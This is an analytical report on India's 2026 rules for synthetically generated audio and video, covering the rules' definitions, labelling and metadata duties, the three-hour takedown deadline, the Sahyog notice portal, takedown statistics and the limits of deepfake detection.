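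The claim that "people cannot tell" is close to the truth for the best new videos but exaggerated for many others. Vaishnaw did not mention the growing distrust of genuine recordings, which may be just as serious. A politician caught on tape can now say the tape is fake, and more people will be willing to believe it. Software can sometimes find traces that people miss, but it is less reliable on fakes made with new generators.

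### Do people believe what deepfakes show?

People can fail to spot a fake without being persuaded by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested persuasion directly. In one experiment with American participants, a deepfake showed a fictional local official admitting on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Of the 37 people who saw it without a warning, 32 thought him guilty because of what the video showed. Only 5 of 48 did when background noise drowned out the confession.

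In another experiment, 87.5% of British participants who saw a deepfake confession by a fictional vegan influencer believed that she had eaten meat, about the same as the 83.3% who believed a real video of the actor. A warning that the video was fake lowered the figure to 56%, which suggests that a policy built on labels may still leave many viewers deceived.

These people and their stories were invented, so the participants had little to go on except the video. A voter who has watched a politician for twenty years has much more to go on. Some participants may also have treated the confession as part of the plot, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge.

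In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. Those who saw the witness were more likely to think the politician guilty, with or without a deepfake warning. They also found her more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because the flaws in a synthetic voice are harder to hear in a less familiar accent. It is unknown whether Indian listeners would react the same way.

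Vaishnaw's statement that "people believe them" is therefore a fair description of the experiments, but people believe other falsehoods too. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared deepfakes of political scandals, made with a professional actor, with the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed the invented scandals, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, but the videos were no more convincing than headlines or sound recordings. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, by Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), describes evidence on the persuasiveness of deepfakes as scarce.

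This weakens the case for treating political deepfakes as a special danger. If a made-up headline works as well as a made-up video, liars can easily switch to headlines when a rule covers only video. The same objection does not apply to sexual images, because a written lie about a woman can be cruel but does not show strangers a naked picture of her.

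## What content do India's rules cover, and how must it be labelled?

The February 2026 rules cover audio, images and video made or altered by computer that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They do not cover text. Online services must block the worst of this material, such as deceptive impersonations and sexual images made without consent, and label the rest.

MeitY published the rules on 10 February in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal, as notification G.S.R. 120(E), and they took effect on 20 February. On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) fixed two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure but not the criminal code, which defines the offences. The definition and the labelling duties did not change. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* also includes answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs), which give useful examples but have no legal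 force.

### The four tests

The legal term for this material is "synthetically generated information" (SGI). Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, quotes the definition, which contains four tests. Content must meet all of them:

- It is audio, visual or both.
- Someone has "created, generated, modified or altered" it, artificially or algorithmically, with a computer.
- It "appears to be real, authentic or true".
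- It shows an individual or event in a way that is, or is likely to seem, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

The first test covers photographs, graphics and sound recordings as well as video, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026).

The second is broader than the word "deepfake" suggests, because the definition does not mention AI. The law firm Khaitan & Co, writing on Mondaq, calls it technology-neutral. A face pasted onto another body with ordinary photo software therefore counts if the result is convincing. This matters in India, where much of the false election material of 2024 involved simple editing. An old photograph with a false caption probably does not count, because the picture itself is unaltered.

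Nanda doubts that the rules' term "computer resource" suits generative AI, since the IT Act was written for predictable, pre-programmed tools. The objection seems weak, because the definition depends on someone having used a computer, and an AI model's output comes from a computer whether or not it is predictable.

The third and fourth tests overlap, but the fourth limits the rules to people and events. A realistic AI picture of an empty beach would pass the third and probably fail the fourth. The definition refers to "any individual", so the person shown does not have to be famous, or perhaps even to exist. MeitY's examples include a cloned voice, a realistic reconstruction of an event, and a picture of someone at an event that never happened.

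None of the four tests requires harm or an intention to deceive. MeitY's plain-language explanation, which the government information portal Vikaspedia repeats, describes SGI as realistic "in a way that may deceive viewers", but those words are not in the definition. If they were, labelling a video honestly could remove the duty to label it, because the label makes the video less deceptive and so could take it out of the definition.

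A harder problem is that the definition names no standard viewer, such as an average adult or someone with experience of AI images, whose perception a platform could use to judge a borderline clip. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) notes that people may disagree about whether something is indistinguishable from reality. The detection experiments support this concern, since the same volunteers found some generators' videos much harder to spot than others'.

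### Exclusions, and why text is outside

Almost every photograph on a modern phone has gone through some software, so the four tests alone would catch a great deal of harmless material. The rules make three exclusions:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, is exempt if it does not materially change or misrepresent the content's substance, context or meaning.
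- Documents, presentations, training materials and research outputs are exempt if people prepare them routinely or in good faith. This includes illustrative and hypothetical content, but not false documents or false electronic records.
- Tools that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability are exempt if they do not generate or manipulate a material part of the original.

MeitY's examples of exempt edits include cropping, and blurring faces or number plates. ThePrint (2026) adds stabilising a shaky video. These edits are exempt only if they meet the rules' conditions. Cropping a video of a speech so that a politician appears to support what he was condemning changes its meaning, so that edit should not qualify for the first exemption.

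The rules are less clear about AI dubbing. MeitY lists translations and subtitles as exempt, but a tool that gives a Hindi speaker a Tamil voice track generates new audio. If that audio is a "material part" of the video, the dub needs a label even when the translation is accurate. This could affect a lot of honest content because India has so many languages.

AI-written text falls outside the definition because it fails the first test. MeitY's October 2025 draft covered "information" of every kind, which could have forced services to label AI-assisted emails and summaries. The narrower definition excludes what Nishith Desai Associates describes as vast amounts of innocuous writing. Ordinary law still applies to text, and intermediaries keep their existing duties over unlawful text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*.

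JSA suggests an exception for text that creates a false document or electronic record. The definition does not seem to support this, because its words about false documents limit one of the exclusions and do not extend SGI to text. This may matter little in practice, since most forged certificates circulate as images. Government statements have been less careful to separate text from SGI. In August 2026 Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, included synthetic text when he told Parliament about the threat of deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

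### What services must block

Rule 3(3) applies to intermediaries whose services may help people create or spread SGI. They must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", which can include automated filters, to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks any Indian law. Four kinds are expressly prohibited:

- sexual or private material, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, and anything obscene, pornographic, "vulgar" or "indecent"
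- false documents and false electronic records
- material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- false portrayals of a real person or event that are "likely to deceive"

The first category has no deception test, so a realistic pornographic deepfake is prohibited even on a website that openly calls it fake. The existing rules therefore go beyond Vaishnaw's October argument about deception. Consent does not make everything in this category lawful, because the rule prohibits explicit AI-made material even when the adult shown agreed to appear.

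A forged degree certificate seems to fail the definition's fourth test because it usually shows neither a person nor an event. Nishith Desai Associates reports that MeitY nevertheless treats fake certificates, official letters and identity cards as unlawful SGI. A defendant could argue that such documents fall outside the definition, but the forgery would still be an offence under other laws.

The fourth category covers most political and financial deepfakes. It includes false portrayals of someone's identity, voice, actions or statements, and fake recordings of riots, attacks or election violence. Nanda considers "likely to deceive" too low a threshold because it requires no harm, whereas Indian courts usually look for some harm in celebrity deepfake cases.

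It is also unclear whether to judge deception before or after a label is added. SGI is by definition likely to pass for real, so without a label, almost any false portrayal of a real person could deceive. If the label counts, a platform might be able to keep a fabricated confession online by labelling it "AI-generated". The structure of Rule 3(3) favours the stricter reading, that a label does not make a deceptive deepfake lawful, because services have to label only the SGI that is not already prohibited.

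It is less certain which companies have these duties. The rules cover services that help people create or share SGI, which Nishith Desai Associates thinks could include messaging apps and cloud storage. But the rules apply only to intermediaries, and MeitY's committee had doubted whether many AI generators qualify. On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether a service qualifies depends on what it does, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that the burden will in practice fall on the platforms that host content. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, wanted AI developers to share that burden.

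### Labels and metadata

SGI that is not prohibited can stay online, but the service must label it prominently. A picture or video needs a notice that people can easily see. Audio needs an audible disclosure at the start. The rules set no size, colour or wording for the label, so a service can choose its own design as long as people can immediately tell that the content is synthetic.

The service must also embed permanent metadata or another technical marker in the file, "to the extent technically feasible". The metadata or marker must include a unique identifier for the intermediary's system used to make or alter the content. Someone who later finds the file could, in principle, trace it to a particular image generator even if the uploader gave no details.

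WITNESS points out that the identifier records which company's tool someone used, not what the tool did. A documentary with AI subtitles could therefore carry the same kind of mark as a video of an invented riot. Subtitles alone should be exempt, but a service that marks every export may mark the documentary anyway. WITNESS would prefer provenance metadata that records each change to the file, as the C2PA standard allows. The rules do not require C2PA or any other common standard, and they leave "technically feasible" undefined.

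Intermediaries must not let users alter, hide or remove the label or the embedded marker. MeitY gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" as examples of options a service should not offer. A user can still crop a picture or record a screen with another company's software, so whether the marks survive depends on the technology.

### Extra duties for large platforms

Rule 4(1A) requires a significant social media intermediary (SSMI), meaning a social media service with more than five million registered users in India, to check content before it goes online. The platform must ask the uploader whether the content is SGI, then use technical tools to check the answer, taking account of the content's nature, format and source. If either the uploader or the check identifies the content as SGI, the platform must add a prominent label.

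MeitY suggests that a platform could ask users "AI-generated: Yes/No", but this is not the same as asking whether content is SGI under the rules. Someone who used AI to remove wind noise from an interview would truthfully answer "yes", although the clip is exempt. A photograph faked by hand in an image editor may well be SGI, but the person who made it would truthfully answer "no". A platform that relied on this question alone would therefore label some exempt content and could miss some SGI, even if every user answered honestly.

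The second step exists because users may be dishonest. Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms to treat a false declaration as a breach of their terms, so the user could lose their account. If a platform knowingly allows, promotes or fails to act on SGI that breaks the rules, the rules treat the platform as having failed in its due diligence, and it can lose safe harbour.

The word "knowingly" ought to protect a platform that misses a well-made fake. But according to SCC Online (2026), a legal news site, an explanatory note to the rule also makes platforms responsible for ensuring that no SGI appears without a declaration or label. Nishith Desai Associates thinks the rules leave open whether a platform could lose its protection over an innocent mistake. The firm warns that platforms may therefore label too much, and that users may then start ignoring labels.

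MeitY also strengthened a separate duty in Rule 4(4). Large platforms, which previously had to "endeavour" to screen content with technology, must now do so.

### Four examples

| Example | Audio or visual? | Made or altered by computer? | Passes for a real person or event? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-corrected photo of a rally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exempt, no label |
| Cloned voice in an advert | Yes | Yes | Yes, if convincing | Blocked if deceptive, otherwise an audible notice |
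| Labelled political satire | Yes | Yes | Depends on its realism | Uncertain if realistic |
| AI-written article | No | Yes | Not relevant | Outside the SGI rules |

The photograph meets all four tests and is exempt only because colour correction is routine editing. If the photographer turned a grey sky orange to suggest that the police had set fire to the street, the edit would change the picture's meaning, so the exemption would no longer apply. The photograph could then fall into the prohibited category for false events.

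Whether services must block a cloned voice depends largely on what listeners are led to believe. If a swindler clones a banker's voice to advertise a worthless investment, the advert misrepresents both the banker's voice and her statements, so services must block it. If an actor licenses her voice to a biscuit company and approves the script, the advert is still SGI because she never spoke the words. It probably needs only an audible notice at the start, since the endorsement is real, although the fourth category contains no express exception for consent.

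A cartoonish video of a minister singing about potholes is unlikely to be SGI, because nobody would mistake it for a real recording. A realistic version is harder to classify. A label helps show that its maker did not mean to deceive, but the prohibition depends on the video's likely effect, and some viewers believe a deepfake despite a warning. A cautious platform could decide that a label is not enough and remove realistic satire even when it is labelled.

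A text article needs no label, even if AI wrote all of it and much of it is false. If it defames someone, ordinary defamation law applies. A realistic AI-made photograph beside the text is treated separately and does need a label. A false story can therefore have a labelled photograph and an unlabelled headline, even if readers find both equally convincing.

### The October 2025 draft

MeitY had proposed a rather different system on 22 October 2025 in its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*.

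| | October 2025 draft | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that reasonably appears authentic, including text | Realistic audio and visual content |
| Exclusions | None | Three |
| Services covered by Rule 3(3) | Those that help create SGI | Those that help create or spread it |
| Main duty | Label everything | Block prohibited SGI, label the rest |
| Size of label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of audio | Prominent, with no fixed size |
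| Metadata | An alternative to a label, if people could see or hear it | Required as well as a label, where feasible |

The 10% rule drew the most obvious objections. On a standard high-definition video, which is 1,080 pixels high, a full-width label would have been 108 pixels high. Read most strictly, the rule would have required six minutes of disclosure in an hour-long podcast. Nanda argues that the figure had no real connection with the label's purpose. A small notice in a clear place can work better than a large one that viewers learn to ignore, so MeitY was probably right to drop the rule, although platforms now have to guess what "prominent" means.

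JSA reports that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, had complained that the draft was too broad and technically difficult. WITNESS made five recommendations and welcomed the narrower definition, the exemption for routine edits and the end of the 10% label. The declaration and verification duties for large platforms hardly changed.

The final rules were stricter in other respects. They added a duty to block prohibited SGI, shorter removal deadlines, and a provision that can lead a service to disclose an offending user's identity to a victim. WITNESS objects that the public never had a chance to comment on these additions. The criticism is fair, because the October consultation was largely about disclosing that content is synthetic, and people who were content with a labelling rule might have had concerns about compulsory filters.

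### The proposal for continuous labels

On 21 April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed tightening the labelling requirement again. Rule 3(3)(a)(ii) currently requires a label that "ensures prominent visibility in the visual display". The new wording would require "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label for the whole duration of the content, ThePrint reported. A ministry official told Deccan Herald that a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough.

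Someone who starts a short video halfway through will miss an opening notice, and someone who reposts only the last ten seconds will cut it out. A continuous label would avoid both problems, but it would also cover part of the picture throughout a film or advert, including one that could not mislead anybody about anything important.

The proposal would not bring back the 10% minimum, so a small mark in the corner could be enough if viewers can see it clearly. It also would not change the rule for audio, so a listener who joins a synthetic podcast after the first minute would still miss the disclosure.

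MeitY added the change to a package of amendments it had published on 30 March, and extended the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May. The package would also bring independent news creators under closer government supervision and require compliance with the ministry's advisories, according to Outlook Money (2026).

MeitY does not appear to have brought the continuous-label rule into force by early December 2026. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might adopt the rule on advisories separately, which suggests that the rest of the package could take longer. The advisory rule would require intermediaries to follow MeitY's clarifications, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. The ministry might then be able to specify a label's size, position or duration without amending the labelling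 rule.

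## How does the three-hour takedown rule work?

Online services in India have three hours to remove unlawful content after they receive a court order or a written notice from an authorised official. The limit is in Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules and was 36 hours until 20 February 2026. It applies to all unlawful content, whether or not anyone used AI to make it. A complaint from an ordinary user does not trigger the three-hour limit, but it can trigger a two-hour limit if the content is an intimate image or an impersonation.

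Some of the pressure for a shorter limit came from members of Parliament worried about the abuse of women. In July 2025, members of the Committee on the Empowerment of Women argued that even a few hours' delay let morphed and intimate images go viral, according to ThePrint's *No platform's ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026). MeitY shortened the limit for those images and everything else at the same time.

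### Who can issue an order

Rule 3(1)(d) applies once a service has "actual knowledge" that it carries unlawful content. Under wording MeitY adopted in October 2025, that knowledge can come only from a court order or a written "reasoned intimation", the rule's term for an official notice, so a complaint alone is not enough.

Only fairly senior officials can issue such a notice:

- In central and state government, the officer must be at least a Joint Secretary, a senior civil servant, or hold an equivalent rank. A Director can do it where there is no Joint Secretary.
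- In the police, the officer must be at least a Deputy Inspector General and have special authorisation from the government.

In February 2026 MeitY added a requirement that the government authorise civil officers by written order. It also clarified that a police force can have several authorised officers. The FAQs in MeitY's *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* give Deputy Inspector General as the minimum rank for authorised officers in general, but the rule applies that minimum only to the police.

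When a platform receives an official notice, it must act on one officer's view that the content is illegal. No judge has to approve the notice, and usually no court has yet considered the content.

The government can also issue blocking orders on specified grounds under section 69A of the IT Act, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). These orders are separate from Rule 3(1)(d). In October 2026, a senior MeitY official said the ministry was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). But X users have received notifications that name MeitY as the source of a block, and at least one cited section 69A. The official may have been referring only to notices under section 79, which mostly come from the police, the states and other ministries.

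### What an order must contain

An official notice must identify the legal provision it relies on, the nature of the unlawful act, and the exact web address or other location of the content. A notice demanding that a platform remove "all fake videos of the finance minister" would not qualify, because it doesn't identify specific items. These requirements took effect on 15 November 2025. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) presents them as safeguards for transparent and proportionate removal.

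As another safeguard, an officer of at least Secretary rank, the top civil service rank in a ministry, must review the notices every month to check that they were necessary, proportionate and lawful. This gives the person who posted the content rather weak protection, because the review can come weeks after the removal and the rule does not require anyone to restore a post if the officer decides that the notice was wrong.

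### How notices travel through Sahyog

The rule requires a notice to be in writing but does not specify how to send it. Most notices go through Sahyog, an online portal that the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) built and launched in October 2024. By March 2026, 42 central, state and territorial agencies could use it to send notices to 66 technology companies and 34 cryptocurrency firms, ThePrint reported.

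The Wire's *Bulk Upload of URLs, Speedy FIRs* describes the process from the portal's unpublished user manual:

1. An official chooses the platform from a menu and selects the legal basis for the notice.
2. The official enters one link or uploads many at once, and picks one or more reasons why the content is unlawful. Supporting evidence is optional.
3. The platform removes the content, asks for more information or explains why it cannot comply.
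4. If the platform objects, the official who sent the notice decides whether to accept the objection.
5. If the platform does not respond within 36 hours, it receives a notice to explain itself. Twelve hours later, the official can upload a first information report, the document that opens a police investigation.

The manual predates the three-hour limit, so its 36-hour and 48-hour steps no longer fit the rule. It is unclear whether the Home Ministry has since shortened them. It is also doubtful whether a reason picked from a menu is enough for a "reasoned" notice. Even if it meets the formal requirement, a reason without evidence gives a platform little help in deciding whether a video of a riot is fake.

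A platform can object, but nothing in Rule 3(1)(d) pauses the three-hour deadline while it waits for an answer. If the three hours start at 10:00 and the platform asks for evidence at 10:30, the deadline is still 13:00, even if it gets no reply.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reportedly connected its own systems to Sahyog. Dureja, in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, writes that Meta can now remove content flagged on the portal without separate human review. The government disputes at least part of this. According to News On AIR (2026), the government's fact-checking unit called an article misleading for claiming that Meta had automated its blocking to meet the deadline and that blocks surged during protests in Delhi. The figures in the rebuttal cover how many links the authorities sent and which authorities sent them, so they do not settle how Meta handles the notices.

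The portal's legality is in dispute. By August 2026 the Supreme Court had paused four High Court challenges to it, according to ThePrint's *Sahyog portal*.

### Is it a rule about AI?

The three-hour limit has never been restricted to AI content, though news reports often present it that way. In August, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described it as a proposal to make platforms remove unlawful AI-generated content within three hours, but the limit had already been in force for more than five months.

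MeitY shortened the takedown deadline to three hours in the same notification that introduced the rules on synthetically generated information (SGI), but the deadline is part of Rule 3(1)(d), an older and much broader provision. That rule covers information that breaks laws on matters such as national security, public order, decency and defamation, and "any information which is prohibited under any law". This can include a genuine video, a pirated film or a paragraph of text. The February amendment confirmed that "information" in this context includes SGI.

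AI-written text is exempt from labelling, but a three-hour takedown order can still apply to it, for example if a court finds an article defamatory.

The word "only" in the rule means that neither a platform's own discoveries nor users' flags start the three-hour clock. ThePrint's account of the new limits extends them to content that a platform learns about "voluntarily", which is wrong for the three-hour limit. A platform that finds prohibited SGI itself still has to act, but under a different clause, which calls for "expeditious and appropriate action" and sets no deadline in hours.

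### The four time limits

MeitY shortened four limits in February. Three of them concern complaints from users.

| What starts the clock | Provision | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order or official notice about unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, including morphed images | Rule 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
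| A request to remove most other kinds of content that a service's terms must forbid | Rule 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | Rule 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

Summaries of the rules differ on what the complaint limits cover. JSA says the two-hour limit applies to "certain law-enforcement requests" and the 36-hour limit to "certain sensitive content". ThePrint says the two-hour limit applies only to deepfake nudity and child sexual abuse material.

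The notification of 10 February changed only the numbers in these three limits, which are all in Rule 3(2) on complaints, so each limit still covers what it covered before. The 2022 text on Indian Kanoon shows that the 72-hour limit, now 36 hours, applied to requests to remove content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), with three exceptions. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the material that services must tell users not to post, and it is not confined to sensitive content. Everything else fell under the 15-day limit, now seven days. The same text also requires a service to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours, which MeitY did not change, so the two-hour deadline for removing an intimate image can pass before the service has to acknowledge the complaint.

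MeitY lists nudity, sexual content, intimate images shared without consent, morphed images and impersonation under the two-hour limit. ThePrint leaves out impersonation, which matters a great deal for deepfakes because a cloned voice in a fraudulent advert can impersonate someone without any sexual content.

Rule 3(2)(b) is for complaints by the person shown in the content or by someone acting for them. But The Wire reported that the Sahyog form lets officials choose the rule as the basis for a notice, so some requests under it come from the police, which may explain JSA's description.

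### Two deepfakes on a Monday morning

Suppose a fake video shows a minister admitting he took a bribe. If an authorised officer's notice reaches the platform at 10:00 on Monday, the platform must remove the video by 13:00. Under the old rule, it would have had until 22:00 on Tuesday.

Suppose that, also at 10:00 on Monday, a teacher complains to the same platform about a deepfake that puts her face on a naked body. The platform has until noon to take it down. Before February, it would have had until 10:00 on Tuesday. She doesn't need a court order or help from a senior police officer.

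| | Clock starts | New deadline | Old deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official notice about the minister's video | Monday 10:00 | Monday 13:00 | Tuesday 22:00 |
| Teacher's complaint about the intimate deepfake | Monday 10:00 | Monday 12:00 | Tuesday 10:00 |

The minister could file his own complaint, as the teacher did. Because the video impersonates him, his complaint should also require removal by noon, an hour before the official notice's deadline. An official notice is more useful when no victim comes forward, or when the fake impersonates nobody, such as a video of an invented riot.

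Neither time limit starts until the platform receives a complaint or notice about the video. If someone posted the minister's video on Friday evening, it may have circulated for more than 60 hours by Monday at 10:00. If the teacher had gone to the police instead, the IT Rules would not have limited how long they took to send a notice. The time limits also apply to each platform separately, so if copies appear on four sites, she has to complain to all four.

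Her complaint may not get the image removed, because the platform must decide for itself whether the rule covers it. An official notice, by contrast, states that the content is illegal. Between April 2024 and May 2025, X received 355 complaints from Indian users about sensitive adult content and acted on 83 of them, according to data the parliamentary committee published and ThePrint reported. Those complaints predate the two-hour limit, and some may have concerned pictures that broke no rule.

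### What a late platform loses

A platform that misses the deadline in Rule 3(1)(d) risks losing safe harbour, and Rule 7 allows it to be punished under other laws, including the criminal code. Rule 3(1)(d) itself sets no fine.

The sanction is the same whether a platform is ten minutes late or ten days late, and it matters only if someone brings a case over the content. If the minister's video comes down at 13:10, few people would think the extra ten minutes worth a lawsuit. But a platform that ignores hundreds of notices about investment fraud could face very large legal liability.

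Platforms nevertheless take the threat seriously. A Meta employee told the news site Newslaundry that the company had to comply with notices under section 79(3)(b) or lose its protection, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. The February amendment also removed one reason to hesitate by stating that a service does not breach the conditions for safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with the rules, even if it uses automated tools. A platform therefore risks its protection if it removes a post too late, but not if it follows a notice that later proves mistaken.

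The government does not seem to have carried out its threat to remove safe harbour. In a report of 23 March 2026, the parliamentary committee found that the authorities had taken no action against any intermediary for non-compliance, despite documented delays. The Home Ministry told the committee that when a platform is late, I4C contacts the company's representative and holds meetings. The committee wanted MeitY to audit the major platforms regularly and impose financial or legal penalties on those that miss the new limits. A graduated fine would suit a short delay better than the loss of safe harbour.

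The new limit was only a month old when the committee reported, so most of the delays it described must have occurred under the old one. There appears to be no public record since then of a platform losing safe harbour for missing the three-hour deadline. In September, Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government had put pressure on Meta in another way, by questioning whether the company counts as an intermediary for advertisements. If it does not, safe harbour would not protect it from liability for a deepfake in a paid advert.

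### The record since February 2026

The government has continued to authorise officials to send notices. On 19 May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its Joint Secretary for films to send them, but only for content that is unlawful under the Cinematograph Act's provision on pirated films. A studio whose new release leaks online may therefore benefit from the three-hour limit as much as the victim of a deepfake. No complete public list of authorised officers appears to exist.

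The number of notices has risen steeply, but the available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms | October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 |
| Orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube | March to July 2026 | About 195,000 |
| Links that authorities flagged for removal | March to July 2026 | 298,000 |
| Items that Meta restricted in India | July to December 2025 | About 41,400 |
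| Items that Meta restricted in India | January to June 2026 | 5.44 million |

Dureja cites figures from The Indian Express that work out to about six orders a day in the earlier period and 1,275 a day in the later one, roughly a 200-fold increase.

That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because an order can list one link or hundreds. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) gives the government's own count of links. If both sets of figures are right, the average order in 2026 covered no more than about one and a half links, whereas many of the earlier orders may have been long lists. The rise is smaller when measured in posts. The Home Ministry took down about 290 posts a day in 2024–25, according to The Wire's *MHA Took Down 290 Posts Per Day in 2024-25 on an Average*, and authorities flagged about 1,950 links a day between March and July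 2026. The later figure is nearly seven times the earlier one, but it counts requests rather than completed removals.

State governments sent about 82% of the links, so ministries in New Delhi are not the main source of the growth. The central government defended the total by arguing that Meta's roughly 600 million Indian users post about 78,700 items every 68 seconds, and that one of those items could reasonably be expected to be unlawful. This fairly answers the claim that the number alone proves abuse, but it does not show that officials picked the right items.

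Meta's content restrictions in India, which rose 131-fold to 5.44 million, are harder to explain. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* takes the figures from the company's transparency report, and Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) adds that only Indonesia had more. Zahra's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* attributes the jump to stricter rules and automated compliance, but Meta restricted about 18 times as many items in six months as the authorities flagged on all platforms in five months.

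Copies may account for much of the gap. Rule 4(4) now requires large platforms to use screening tools that also look for exact copies of content already removed under Rule 3(1)(d), so one notice about a popular video could lead to thousands of removals. A single link may also point to an account with many posts. Meta's total may include restrictions that had nothing to do with Sahyog, and it covers seven weeks before the new limit took effect.

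None of these figures shows how many of the items were deepfakes. The government says most of the unlawful content I4C reported over the past two years involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, or offences against women and children. All three categories can include deepfakes, but also ordinary photographs and text messages. Dureja found deepfakes among the Instagram posts that users said had disappeared, along with posts about student protests, fuel policy and a state election.

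The most important figures for judging the deadline do not appear to be public. They include the share of notices that platforms obey within three hours, the average response time, the number of objections that officials accept, and the results of the monthly reviews. There is also no published count of complaints under the two-hour limit, which probably matters more for women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes. Surya and Usmani report that a request for information about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to similar questions sent to the Delhi police.

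Users whose posts are taken down may now be told why. The IT Rules do not require anyone to notify them of an order, although a High Court has held that such notice is essential, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). In an advisory reported on 2 December, MeitY asked platforms to share takedown notices with affected users and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory excludes Section 69A orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). MeitY's proposal to make its advisories binding does not appear to have taken effect, so a platform that does not share a notice may face no penalty.

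## Can technology identify deepfakes reliably enough for these rules?

Technology can help platforms label much AI-made media, but it cannot yet reliably identify deepfakes without human help. It works best when the company behind an AI generator marks its output and the platform reads the mark. Scammers and abusers can choose tools that add no mark. Platforms then have to rely on software that looks for traces of AI in the file. This software does no better than guessing on some of the newest videos.

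### What "techno-legal" means

The phrase predates Vaishnaw's October speech. In the November 2025 Guidelines, MeitY described India's approach as a "techno-legal framework" supported by voluntary measures and digital public infrastructure, the government's term for shared systems such as its digital identity and payment networks.

On 23 January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science, published the white paper *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. The framework combines legal safeguards, rules for individual sectors and technical controls, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance* (2026). Asia Insurance Post says it aims to reduce risks while preserving flexibility and innovation.

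A purely legal rule would forbid deceptive deepfakes and punish the people who make them. A techno-legal rule also requires companies to build compliance into their software, for example by having an image generator mark every picture it produces. Such a rule can work at a scale no police force could match, but only if the software works as lawmakers assume.

The Adviser's office described India's ability to govern AI as fragmented, reactive and vulnerable to misuse, and listed deepfake abuse among the risks, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*. It also warned that AI would probably keep outpacing safeguards until those safeguards worked at scale. MeitY published its deepfake rules 18 days later.

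Those rules rely on technology for four tasks:

- blocking prohibited synthetically generated information (SGI)
- marking lawful SGI
- checking what uploaders declare about their content
- finding copies of material that a platform has already removed

The last task is the easiest, because the software only has to compare an upload with a file it already has. The first is the hardest, because the software must judge whether content is unlawful as well as whether it is synthetic. WITNESS points out that automated systems cannot reliably determine consent, and even a perfect deepfake detector would not change that, because an intimate image of a real person may look the same whether or not she agreed to it.

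MeitY seems to have recognised that platforms were not ready. Officials said they would give companies time to integrate labelling technology before strictly enforcing the rules, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026), which cites The Economic Times. Companies would have to show on request that their tools were reliable, but the article mentions no test or minimum accuracy, so it is unclear what they would have to prove.

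### Provenance metadata

The best-developed standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, whose records are also called Content Credentials. A generator that follows the standard records that it made the picture, computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches the file.

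A digital signature makes the record of a picture's origin hard to forge, but the record can still be separated from the picture. Many apps discard metadata when they re-encode an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original record. Most genuine photographs have no such record either, so viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

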